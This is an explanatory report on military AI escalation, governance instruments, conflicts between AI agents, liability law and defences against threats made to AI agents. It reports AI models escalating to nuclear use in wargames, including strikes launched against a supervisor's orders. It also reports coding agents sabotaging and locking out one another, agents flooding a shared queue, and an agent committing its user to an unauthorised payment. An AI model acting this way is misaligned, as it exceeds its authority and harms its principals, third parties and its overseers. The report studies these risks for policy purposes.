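GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game it played against another model, while Claude, which escalated much further, won all of its open-ended games. A defence ministry that chose the AI adviser with the best record in games like these would choose an aggressive one.

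### Does escalation come from the model, the prompt or the game?

More realistic scenarios seem to produce less extreme results. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, by Leo Keay for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes simulations of a US–China war over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider war involving Russia in 2035. Keay gave the model military doctrine, historical cases and findings from earlier wargames, made it weigh escalation against restraint, and repeated the process hundreds of times. A side usually turned to nuclear weapons when it was about to lose the regional war, well before its survival was at stake. Nuclear use tended to stay limited, and most conflicts ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining.

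The essay doesn't report how often nuclear weapons were used, so it can't show that Payne's rate was too high. Keay found the same pattern in exercises with human players, but this confirmation is less independent than it seems because the model had been exposed to writing about wargames. The two studies' findings also overlap considerably. Payne's models, too, usually stopped short of all-out war, and GPT-5.2 became most dangerous when it was about to lose.

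*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) questions whether the models themselves cause escalation. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. The AI players set their own goals and described their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war, and did so again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

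There are three proposed explanations for the escalation. Payne attributes it to the models themselves. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, whom League and Dawson quote, blame the training text, which contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson suspect that the game's goals cause it. They ran each version only a few times, and they say they can't tell which explanation is right because their game differed from Payne's in both its goals and the form of its moves.

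The proposed test would use one fixed version of a model and one scenario. Some runs would give the players a goal and others wouldn't, and each group would include runs with a menu of actions and runs with free text. This would take a few hundred runs. With 300, divided evenly, each comparison would have 150 runs on either side, and the margin of error on a difference in the rate of nuclear use would be at most about 11 percentage points. That is precise enough to show whether either factor could explain a gap as wide as the one between near-universal nuclear use and almost none.

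More runs of the same model can't reveal a bias that every run shares, as League and Dawson point out, so researchers also need to compare models with one another and with people. A model may also repeat history instead of reasoning about the situation. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened in the game.

If goals do turn out to cause the escalation, that would not be very reassuring, because real governments have goals in a crisis, such as settling a border dispute on their own terms. An AI adviser that avoids escalation only when it has no goal is of little use to them. The finding would still be valuable, since an armed force can rewrite instructions much more easily than it can retrain a model.

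But instructions may not be enough. Xu and colleagues (2025) found that some of 12 more recent models launched nuclear strikes in simulations even against a supervisor's orders, and that better reasoning didn't reduce the risk. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites these results as evidence that current safety methods can't guarantee how a model will behave in military use.

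### The rules in December 2026

No treaty deals specifically with military AI. The existing measures are one country's internal policy, political statements, and United Nations resolutions and talks. The laws of war and the UN Charter's ban on aggression apply whatever technology a state uses.

| Instrument | Who accepted it | What it asks for | How anyone checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons (2012, revised 2023) | Binding within the US Department of Defense | Human judgement over the use of force, testing, senior review | The department reviews itself |
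| US–China statement (2024) | Presidents Biden and Xi | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No procedure |
| UN resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command (2025) | 118 states for, 9 against, 44 abstaining | Human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI | No procedure |
| UN resolution 80/57 on autonomous weapons (2025) | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining | Progress in the Geneva weapons talks, with a view to later negotiations | No procedure |
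| Geneva weapons talks (November 2026) | Participating states, by consensus | Work on a possible accord until 2028 | Nothing to check yet |
| REAIM declarations (2023, 2024, 2026) | About 60, about 60 and 35 states | Voluntary principles for responsible military AI | No procedure |

The American directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the most detailed. It sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons and aims to make failures less likely and less harmful. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive also requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt, so the department already accepts that testing a system in isolation is not enough. But these tests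 apply only to weapons, so they don't cover an AI system that advises a general to impose a blockade.

The directive binds only U.S. Department of Defense bodies, and outsiders can't easily tell how well they follow it. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has said little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons.

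The department can also rewrite its own directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. Part of the aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The terms described above come from the 2023 text.

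### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was a political statement that did not define control or provide for inspections. Kimball sees a growing international consensus behind the principle but writes that nuclear-armed states have not held sustained discussions about how to apply or enforce it. In September 2026 he urged Donald Trump and Xi to open talks on AI in nuclear weapons systems at their planned summit in Washington.

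Nuclear-armed states are less willing to accept the principle when other countries write the text. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23, concerns AI in the systems leaders use to command and communicate with nuclear forces. The United States, Russia, Britain and France were among the nine states that voted against it, according to the United Nations. Every other nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) still describes the resolution as a useful platform for further talks. General Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding, even on the states that vote for them.

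Human control of the launch decision also leaves much of the problem unaddressed. Suppose an AI system interprets radar data, estimates the enemy's intentions and gives a president one recommended option with eight minutes to decide. If the president approves it, a person has made the decision. Two states could enter a nuclear war by following such recommendations without either breaking its promise of human control.

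States may have a reason to weaken human control. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems can be more credible, because a leader has less chance to back down. Such threats might deter an enemy in normal times, but the automation removes the person who could recognise a false alarm.

### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks

The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), resolution 80/57, has much broader support than the nuclear resolution. Its draft listed miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts among the dangers, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The resolution left it to members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified, to turn these concerns into rules.

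The members held a review conference there in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules (Associated Press, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*). Activists blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States. Decisions require consensus, so any country can block one.

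Members of a treaty would have to agree on what it regulates. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* adds that people routinely confuse operator-supervised weapons with fully autonomous ones. Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would probably leave out software that only gives advice. The treaty could still help prevent escalation by keeping people involved when drones or missiles from two sides meet, because those systems are the most able to exchange fire before anyone intervenes.

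### The rules for military advice

CSIS proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This would bring much more software under the American directive, but not AI systems that advise on whether to mobilise an army or ignore an ultimatum. In most crises, those choices come before anyone selects a target.

A separate series of UN resolutions comes closer to covering such advisers. The General Assembly first addressed military AI as a whole in December 2024, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* includes decision-support systems in the subject. A follow-up resolution passed in committee in November 2025 by 166 votes to 5. Its main new proposal, the Dutch delegate told the committee, was three days of informal discussions in Geneva in 2026. The United States and Russia opposed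 both this resolution and the one on nuclear command, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. At a UN meeting in September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any centralised international control of AI.

Outside the UN, states have discussed military AI at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first, in The Hague in 2023, produced a general call to action that both the United States and China endorsed. The second, in Seoul in 2024, produced a more detailed blueprint, which China did not endorse. The blueprint went further than the US–China statement because it called for human involvement in actions that inform a nuclear decision, as well as in those that carry it out. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed, and neither the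 United States nor China was among them.

The REAIM texts encourage risk assessment, testing and training, so a conscientious government could read them as a reason to test its AI advisers for escalation. But they don't set a test or require anyone to report results. Neither they nor the other instruments require a state to find out how its advisory system behaves when the other side has one too. Governments have full legal power to order such tests of their own systems, but they lack an agreed method, and the wargame studies show that it still needs a lot of work.

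### Can arms control work on software?

Fujimoto and Benz, of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, argue that nuclear arms control agreements reduced the danger between states that remained enemies, because both sides gained from removing the most destabilising weapons. The same reasoning applies to two states whose AI advisers might draw them into a war that neither wants.

Those agreements relied on physical checks. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz write that AI has no equivalent, because researchers can't yet examine a model's internal workings and reach a conclusion that experts on both sides would accept. They also cite Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's points that private companies lead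 AI development, that AI is digital, and that it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate.

Secrecy makes verification even harder. A state would have to show a rival how its AI adviser reasons in a crisis, which would help the rival predict and exploit it. An inspector who approved a model also couldn't be sure that the army was still using it later, or with the same instructions. The sceptics currently have the better case about treaties that limit what military models may do.

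Arms control has always included measures other than limits. Fujimoto and Benz point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation, and suggest that the time for formal AI arms control may not have come yet. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and in 1972 they agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. Checking whether the other side kept its distance at sea did not require inspecting its equipment.

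Some rules for AI could also cover conduct that other states can see. Two states might agree to use the hotline and wait an hour before answering an unexplained incident with force, except in self-defence. A reply within seconds would show that a state had broken the rule, though waiting the hour wouldn't prove that a person had thought about the reply. The rule would still slow the exchange, which removes much of the danger from automated replies.

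Kimball's proposals differ widely in how much they depend on verification. He wants nuclear-armed states to commit formally to human control, hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation, and report regularly on their use of AI, with independent audits. A rival would have trouble confirming that a firebreak exists, but a state has its own reasons to install one, since an accidental nuclear war would destroy it too.

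An armed force also does not need a treaty to test its AI adviser against several foreign models, with and without deadlines, and see whether each pair escalates more than either model does with a cautious partner. The difficulty of verifying software is therefore a poor reason not to run such tests. Competition is a more serious obstacle, because a government may prefer a forceful adviser if it thinks the enemy has one. In that case, private tests will not remove the need for an agreement.

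Government laboratories have begun to take an interest, as the work from Livermore and Pacific Northwest shows. Outside researchers could run League and Dawson's first experiment with an ordinary commercial model. But to test the AI advisers that armed forces use, they would need access to classified scenarios, instructions and data, which only governments can grant.

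## Who deals with AI agents that fight outside markets and war?

Most AI agents will write software, arrange travel and share computer systems with other agents, and will never set prices, trade shares or advise generals. No specialist regulator is responsible for what happens when these agents interfere with each other. The remaining safeguards are general law, which mostly acts after the damage, and companies' interest in selling agents that work.

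### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Anthropic's August 2026 study, which included the pricing game, also included an experiment on conflicting instructions. The researchers told three copies of the same model to rewrite one piece of software, each in a different programming language. The copies could not all succeed, and none knew about the others at first. The researchers watched them for four hours and did 120 runs with each model. They had seen similar behaviour in real use.

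All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. The agents sabotaged one another's work with growing aggression while protecting their own. The researchers sorted the results into four groups:

- Force: one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one of the agents gave up.
- Truce: all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- Unsettled: the agents never resolved it.

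Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. The agents that reached a truce had usually worked out that the others were following different instructions, not attacking them. They often apologised, undid their sabotage and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to be bound by the result of a contest.

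The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended, so it makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. In some runs, one agent won by force and then reversed what it had done. Anthropic concludes that its more capable models are not reliably more cooperative, and that they can take forceful action more quickly. If a fight makes a company's software unavailable for an hour, the outage still harms the company even if the agents apologise afterwards.

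All three agents also ran on the same model, which may have made it easier for them to understand one another. The experiment doesn't show whether agents from competing developers would make peace as readily.

### Agents that all have the same idea

Agents can also harm each other even when their goals are compatible. In the job-queue experiment, where the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests, the agents were only trying to get their own jobs through. They had no other way to coordinate, so they set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second.

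Anthropic blames this on conformity among copies of one model. People using the queue would probably have tried several approaches, and some would have waited. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their copy of a project.

Suppose ten agents share a queue that accepts requests at random, and each sends one request a minute. Each gets 10% of the capacity. If one agent starts sending ten requests a minute, it gets 10 of every 19 places, or about 53%. If all ten do the same, each gets 10% again, but the system has to handle ten times as many requests.

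The owner of a system can prevent agents from fighting over it by limiting how many requests each agent may send. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents agree on good practice, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how cooperative the model is. A fixed limit seems more dependable, as long as nobody can get around it by running more agents.

### Bargaining with a weaker agent

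Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents that represented different people. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent had $100 to spend and bargained with the other agents without consulting anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

The researchers also ran three other versions of the market, but nobody carried out the deals from those. Two of the four versions used only Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Instructions to bargain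 aggressively made no significant difference.

People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of deals on a seven-point scale, and the average was 4.06 for Haiku's deals and 4.05 for Opus's. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. This was a small trial among colleagues with little at stake, so the price gap could be quite different in a commercial market.

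Several older bodies of law could apply to AI models that make deals on people's behalf. Anthropic says the policy and legal frameworks for such models "simply don't exist yet", which is true of rules written specially for them.

### Contracts and exceeded instructions

Contract law probably covers the ordinary deals in Project Deal, because the employees had authorised their agents to trade. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology. It sees "no special difficulty" in contracts about AI, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). But CMS's *UKJT consultation* notes that the taskforce's draft left out how contracts are formed, which is where bargaining between two agents raises doubt.

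Contract law also does little for the person who got $38 for the bicycle. Courts don't normally undo a deal because one side bargained badly, and nobody in Project Deal cheated.

The law of agency, which decides when one party can bind another, matters when an AI agent exceeds its instructions. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

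A human representative can bind an employer to an unauthorised deal if the employer's conduct made the representative appear to have authority. A court might apply the same rule to somebody who lets an AI agent negotiate by email. That would protect the other side, but it would bind the user to a promise they never wanted to make.

### Sabotage without a saboteur

Computer misuse law is the obvious candidate for dealing with the three agents that sabotaged each other. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, published by GovInfo, makes it an offence to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation by knowingly sending a program or command. Permission to use the system is not necessarily a defence. In *United States v. Michael Thomas*, published by Hall Approved, a jury convicted an employee who had sabotaged his company's systems after it fired a colleague. The repairs cost more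 than $130,000.

Thomas meant to do damage, but the users of the three agents would only have asked for some software in a different language. The Ninth Circuit considered a related problem in August 2026, when it ruled on Amazon's attempt to keep out a shopping assistant made by the AI company Perplexity. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person" and held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). One judge had asked at the hearing whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a report on Stockopedia.

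If courts treat agents as tools, they will have to look for intent among the people who use or build them, and they may find none if the fight was accidental. But the ruling doesn't settle whether courts will treat all agents this way. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or intruder* (2026) stresses that the ruling depended on the user's own browser communicating with Amazon. A court might rule differently on an agent that contacts another company's servers directly or acts with less direction from its user.

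### Negligence and defective products

Negligence law fits these conflicts better because it applies when somebody fails to take reasonable care. A company that gave an agent full control of a shared system without checking who else was using it might well have been careless. The UK taskforce concludes that negligence law can apply to AI, but that a company can't be vicariously liable for an AI system, as it can for an employee, because the system is not a legal person. The company could still be liable for an employee's careless use of an AI system.

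English law also addresses harms with many small causes. If several companies' agents together overload a service, each company can say that the service would have failed even without its agents' requests. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts couldn't hold a company liable if it "materially contributed" to the damage. The claimant would still have to show that the company had breached a duty of care, and English negligence law seldom compensates people who have lost only money.

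Yao compares an agent that departs from its task to an employee on a "frolic". Under US law, an employer is normally not liable for what an employee does on a frolic. Responsibility may then shift to the developer if a court finds the product defective. California's AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability simply by arguing that the system acted autonomously. It doesn't specify how to divide responsibility among them.

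The EU's new product liability directive will cover software that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). Injured people won't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that a defect caused the harm. Courts may consider the foreseeable effects of other connected products when deciding whether a product is defective, so the directive takes some interaction harms into account.

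But according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), only natural persons can claim, and only for injury, damage to property or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. A company whose agents ruined a software project could claim nothing. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses either, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. So a person whose agent loses money in a dispute with another agent can't claim compensation under it.

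*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes unjust enrichment as another possible route, in which a court makes a developer give up profits it gained unfairly at other people's expense. That could help if a developer profited from an aggressive agent, but when a fight leaves everyone worse off, there may be little profit to recover.

### Why liability may not prevent a fight

Legal claims can compensate victims without preventing the next conflict. They change behaviour only if somebody can foresee the harm and expects to pay for it.

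Such harm is hard to foresee because each user may give a sensible instruction without knowing about the others. Yao notes that American courts generally require the harm to have been foreseeable, but neither users nor developers can predict every step an agent will take. Some scholars reply that it is enough to foresee the general kind of failure. Their argument becomes stronger as researchers publish more experiments, since a developer that has read Anthropic's study can hardly be surprised when agents fight.

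Courts would still have to decide who was to blame. Yao proposes using the log of what a user and an agent did to find where the agent went beyond its authorised task. In a fight between two agents, though, each log might show its own agent responding to interference. Investigators would need both logs, and the second might belong to a competitor on another continent. The chief executive of the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, has said that it needs to be easier to prove what caused AI harm, according to CMS's *Who pays when AI causes harm?* (2026).

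Small losses create another problem, because few companies would sue over $2,000. If each conflict costs another company that much, but only one victim in 100 identifies the responsible owner and recovers the money, the owner expects to pay $20 per conflict. The owner then has no financial reason to spend more than $20 on preventing one.

Clearer liability rules would help somewhat, because insurers and business customers would start asking for safeguards. The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member argued that the EU's AI Act was already a full rulebook. Even if new rules are adopted, a lawsuit takes months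 or years, and the agents in Anthropic's experiment could lock one another out within hours.

### Will companies fix this for their own sake?

A sceptic could argue that the law hardly matters because nobody wants to buy agents that fight. This is a good argument when one company runs all the agents, because that company suffers the wasted computing time, delays and broken software, and so has a strong reason to stop the conflict. It may only need to give the task to one agent or make agents reserve a file before changing it.

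Developers already seem to be making progress on such customers' problems. Anthropic also had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game together. The largest groups running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but adopted few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Groups running newer models adopted most of theirs. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did this mainly by keeping out of each other's files, while those running Sonnet 5 had a high adoption rate and actually collaborated. The games were still bad. A safety funder would add little here, since companies that sell teams of agents need to solve the same problem.

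The incentive is weaker when the agents have different owners. Suppose an aggressive agent gains its owner $100 by pushing ahead on a shared system, but costs the other owner $150. If both agents hold back, neither owner gains or loses. If both are aggressive, each owner loses $50. Yet an owner is $100 better off with an aggressive agent, whatever the other agent does. A developer that sold only considerate agents could therefore lose customers, even though all customers would be better off if everyone bought considerate agents.

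The numbers would improve if the owners dealt with each other repeatedly and could retaliate or take their business elsewhere. Market concentration may also help. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic supply most agents, as the French competition authority found, the same developer will often have customers on both sides of a conflict and so have more reason to prevent it.

However, Project Deal gives a reason not to rely too much on customers. Participants didn't notice that their own agents were getting them worse prices. They would be even less likely to notice, or to mind, that their agents were harming strangers.

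The owners of shared systems have stronger incentives to act than the agents' users do, and they can keep agents out. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase said it was blocking outside agents from customers' accounts because of security risks (Hong 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). It also warned that customers who gave an agent their login details would bear any losses. This protects the bank, but customers lose whatever useful work the agents could have done.

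To block agents, a platform must also be able to recognise them. Before Amazon sued, Perplexity had declined to give its assistant an identifier that would have let Amazon detect and block it. Amazon can still restrict agents through its terms of service, but developers whose products depend on access have a commercial reason to make those terms hard to enforce.

Anthropic writes that "nothing suggests" these failures "will fix themselves". Its own results suggest otherwise for agents run by one company, but the judgement seems right for agents with different owners, because better models don't by themselves change who bears the losses from a conflict.

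### Rules for agents with different owners

The penalties that reduced collusion between pricing agents come from a more general proposal. *Institutional AI* recommends governing agents through public rules that don't depend on what happens inside a model. A program would monitor the agents' actions and messages and apply the same kind of rising penalties.

As with price-fixing, the expected penalty would have to exceed the gain from breaking the rule, which is $100 in the shared-system example. Unlike a lawsuit, the system could act during the conflict.

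The rules would have to distinguish aggression from ordinary work. An agent that stops another agent's program may be sabotaging a competitor or fixing a fault, and the two can look identical from outside. *Institutional AI* also acknowledges that a system whose only penalty is suspension treats a small mistake like a serious attack, while one with many grades of penalty is harder to set up and understand.

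A cloud computing company could apply such rules to every agent on its machines, because it can see what they do and cut off their access. Agents that meet by email or on the open web have no common host, so their owners would first have to agree on who writes the rules, who can see the agents' records and who collects the fines.

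## Is anyone making AI systems resistant to threats?

An AI agent on the open web may have nobody to ask for help when another agent threatens it. A threat is a conditional promise to do harm that the threatener would not otherwise want to do. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. The advertisements are useful to Alice only as a way to make Bob leave. If they would bring in enough customers to cover their cost, she would want to run them whatever Bob did, and her message would be a warning rather than a threat.

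An agent can resist threats by making them unprofitable, or by limiting the damage when threateners carry them out. Governments have mostly tried to make threats unprofitable, while a small group of AI researchers is working on limiting the damage.

### Giving in and refusing

Suppose Bob loses 10 if he gives in and 100 if Alice carries out her threat. If his agent considers only this threat, it should give in whenever it estimates more than a 10% chance that Alice will follow through. But each concession makes further threats more attractive to Alice and to anyone else who hears about it.

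Suppose also that Alice gains 10 if the agent gives in and loses 1 if she carries out the threat, which she always does when the agent refuses. If q is the chance that the agent gives in, a threat is profitable on average when 10q is greater than 1 − q, or when q is above about 9%. Alice would therefore still profit from threatening an agent that refuses four threats out of five.

The agent therefore has to refuse almost every time, and threateners have to know that it will. If they don't know, the threats continue and Bob loses 100 each time. An agent that gives in 90% of the time loses an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19 per threat, so refusing every threat is better only if it makes more than 81% of the threats disappear. Even a well-known policy of refusal fails against threateners that ignore it, such as a program that threatens everybody without checking who pays.

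### Extortion law, ransom bans and deterrence

Criminal law makes threats riskier for the person making them. In England, the Theft Act 1968 defines blackmail as an unwarranted demand with menaces, made to gain money or property or to make someone else lose it, and sets a maximum sentence of 14 years. The threatened act doesn't have to be illegal.

The law deters only people the police might catch. Most gangs that attack British organisations with ransomware (software that locks or steals data until the victim pays) operate from Russia and other countries that do not routinely cooperate with British police, according to the Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment (accessible version)* (2025).

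Some governments have therefore tried to stop victims from paying ransoms. North Carolina and Florida prohibit public bodies from paying, according to Covington's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026). On 3 December 2026 the British government confirmed that it would ban payments by hospitals, schools, councils and operators of critical infrastructure. The ban is meant to make these organisations less attractive targets, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). Parliament still has to pass it as part of the National Security Bill.

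A ban helps a hospital commit to not paying a ransom, because its managers can no longer decide to pay under pressure. But an obvious weakness of the British plan is that the government won't publish a full list of the infrastructure operators the ban covers, for security reasons, though it will tell operators whether they are covered. *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) reports that a government spokesperson gave no answer when asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell which victims it covers.

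The United States has refused to make concessions to hostage-takers since 1973. That year, while terrorists in Sudan were holding two American diplomats, President Nixon told reporters that his government would not give in to blackmail. The terrorists heard the broadcast and killed both men and a Belgian official within hours. According to RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014), Nixon's answer to a question about that one case became general policy.

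Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation instead of refusal. A nuclear threat against a state that can survive an attack and strike back is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. This works only if the victim knows who attacked and can hurt them.

### Does refusing to pay reduce attacks?

The evidence that payment bans reduce attacks is weak. The Home Office put no monetary value on the benefits of its proposals because it was too uncertain how criminals would respond, and it expected attacks to continue until criminals learned that victims wouldn't pay. It also thought a partial ban was unlikely to push attacks onto other businesses, because gangs mostly attack whoever happens to be vulnerable. But by the same reasoning, a ban is also unlikely to deter gangs from attacking hospitals.

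In *Assessing UK Ransomware Policy*, MacColl and Mott report that the 38 participants in a workshop, mostly from industry, raised much the same doubt. They added that British victims are probably less than a tenth of the world total, so losing some of their payments would hardly damage the ransomware business. MacColl thinks it would probably take a full ban to make criminals "sit up and take notice", according to RUSI's *Businesses banned from paying hackers’ ransoms to target cybercrime* (2025). Ruling out negotiations has a benefit separate from deterrence. A North Carolina official told Government Technology that it lets victims concentrate on restoring their services.

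Worldwide, ransomware victims have become much less willing to pay, but attacks have not fallen. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives estimates from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. The share of victims who paid fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025. In 2025 gangs claimed 50% more attacks than the year before, and the median payment rose to nearly $60,000. Chainalysis traced about $820 million in payments that year, compared with an initial count of $813 million for 2024, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Gangs therefore earned about a third less per claimed attack, but seem to have made up for it by attacking more often and demanding more from those who paid.

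These figures don't show that refusal is useless. Gangs often publish the names of victims who don't pay, so some of the rise in claimed attacks may be because more victims are refusing to pay. Attacks can also still be very profitable at a payment rate of 28.8%, since each attempt costs little.

Research on kidnapping is no more encouraging. A RAND study in the 1970s found little correlation between governments' negotiating policies and later political kidnappings, partly because kidnappers also wanted publicity. RAND's more recent *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* also casts doubt on whether the policy works, although it mentions one study that found paying ransoms would have led to more kidnappings.

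However, refusing to pay ransoms can put hostages in greater danger. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* found that Americans were about a fifth of the Westerners taken hostage since 2001, but 41 of the 90 murdered by their captors. On those figures, captors killed American hostages at roughly three times the rate of other Western hostages. New America attributes this partly to the United States' prominence and partly to its policy of refusing to pay ransoms.

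Refusing to pay a ransomware gang may cost less than paying. In industry research that the Home Office cites, businesses that paid had average costs of $5.06 million, not counting the ransom, compared with $5.17 million for those that didn't.

### When both sides are AI agents

English blackmail law depends partly on what the person making the demand believed, so it is much better suited to a criminal who tells an agent to extort people than to an agent that comes up with the threat by itself. Even if a court were willing to hold the agent's owner responsible, the victim might not be able to find out who the owner was.

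AI also makes threats easier to make and carry out. One program could threaten thousands of agents at once. If Alice loses 0.1 instead of 1 when she carries out a threat, she gains on average from making threats even if the agent gives in only 1% of the time.

Anyone who buys access to the model behind Bob's agent can also try different threats on it in private and use the one that works best. This partly helps Bob, because threateners would notice a policy of refusal built into a popular model much more easily than a ban with a secret list of members. But they could just as easily discover the exceptions to that policy.

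Current models may not be good at telling which threats matter. In early trials, Oesterheld and colleagues found that some language models seemed inclined never to give in, while even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. They suggest that training text contains few truly pointless threats, so models treat the target as having a reason to care. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

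Refusing every threat still leaves one serious risk. If Alice builds an agent that always carries out its threats, Bob builds one that never gives in, and neither learns of the other's decision in time, Bob loses 100.

### Surrogate goals

Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, proposed a way to make that outcome less harmful. A surrogate goal is a harmless extra goal that draws threats away from what an agent's owner values. In Bob's case it would work like this:

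1. Before anyone threatens him, Bob gives his agent the extra goal of preventing people from burning their own money to put pressure on it. Bob himself doesn't mind if they do.
2. The agent treats a threat to burn $100 exactly as it would treat a threat to spend $100 on negative advertisements.
3. Alice finds out. Burning the money would cost her the same as the advertisements, and the threat is just as likely to work, so she threatens to burn it.
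4. If the agent gives in, Bob loses as much as he would have lost before. If it refuses and Alice follows through, she burns $100 and Bob's business is unharmed.

With the earlier numbers, Bob's expected loss falls from 19 to 9, because he still loses 10 in the 90% of cases when his agent gives in but now loses nothing when it doesn't. Alice gains and loses as much as before.

Baumann's example of a surrogate goal was to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Such spheres hardly ever occur, so the goal wouldn't distract the agent from its normal work. Baumann also suggested that the goal could stay dormant until somebody makes a threat, but the agent would then need to tell threats from ordinary bargaining, which is difficult.

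A surrogate goal doesn't stop extortion. Alice still gets what she wants 90% of the time, and may use what she gains to threaten others. Baumann therefore proposed combining surrogate goals with other defences.

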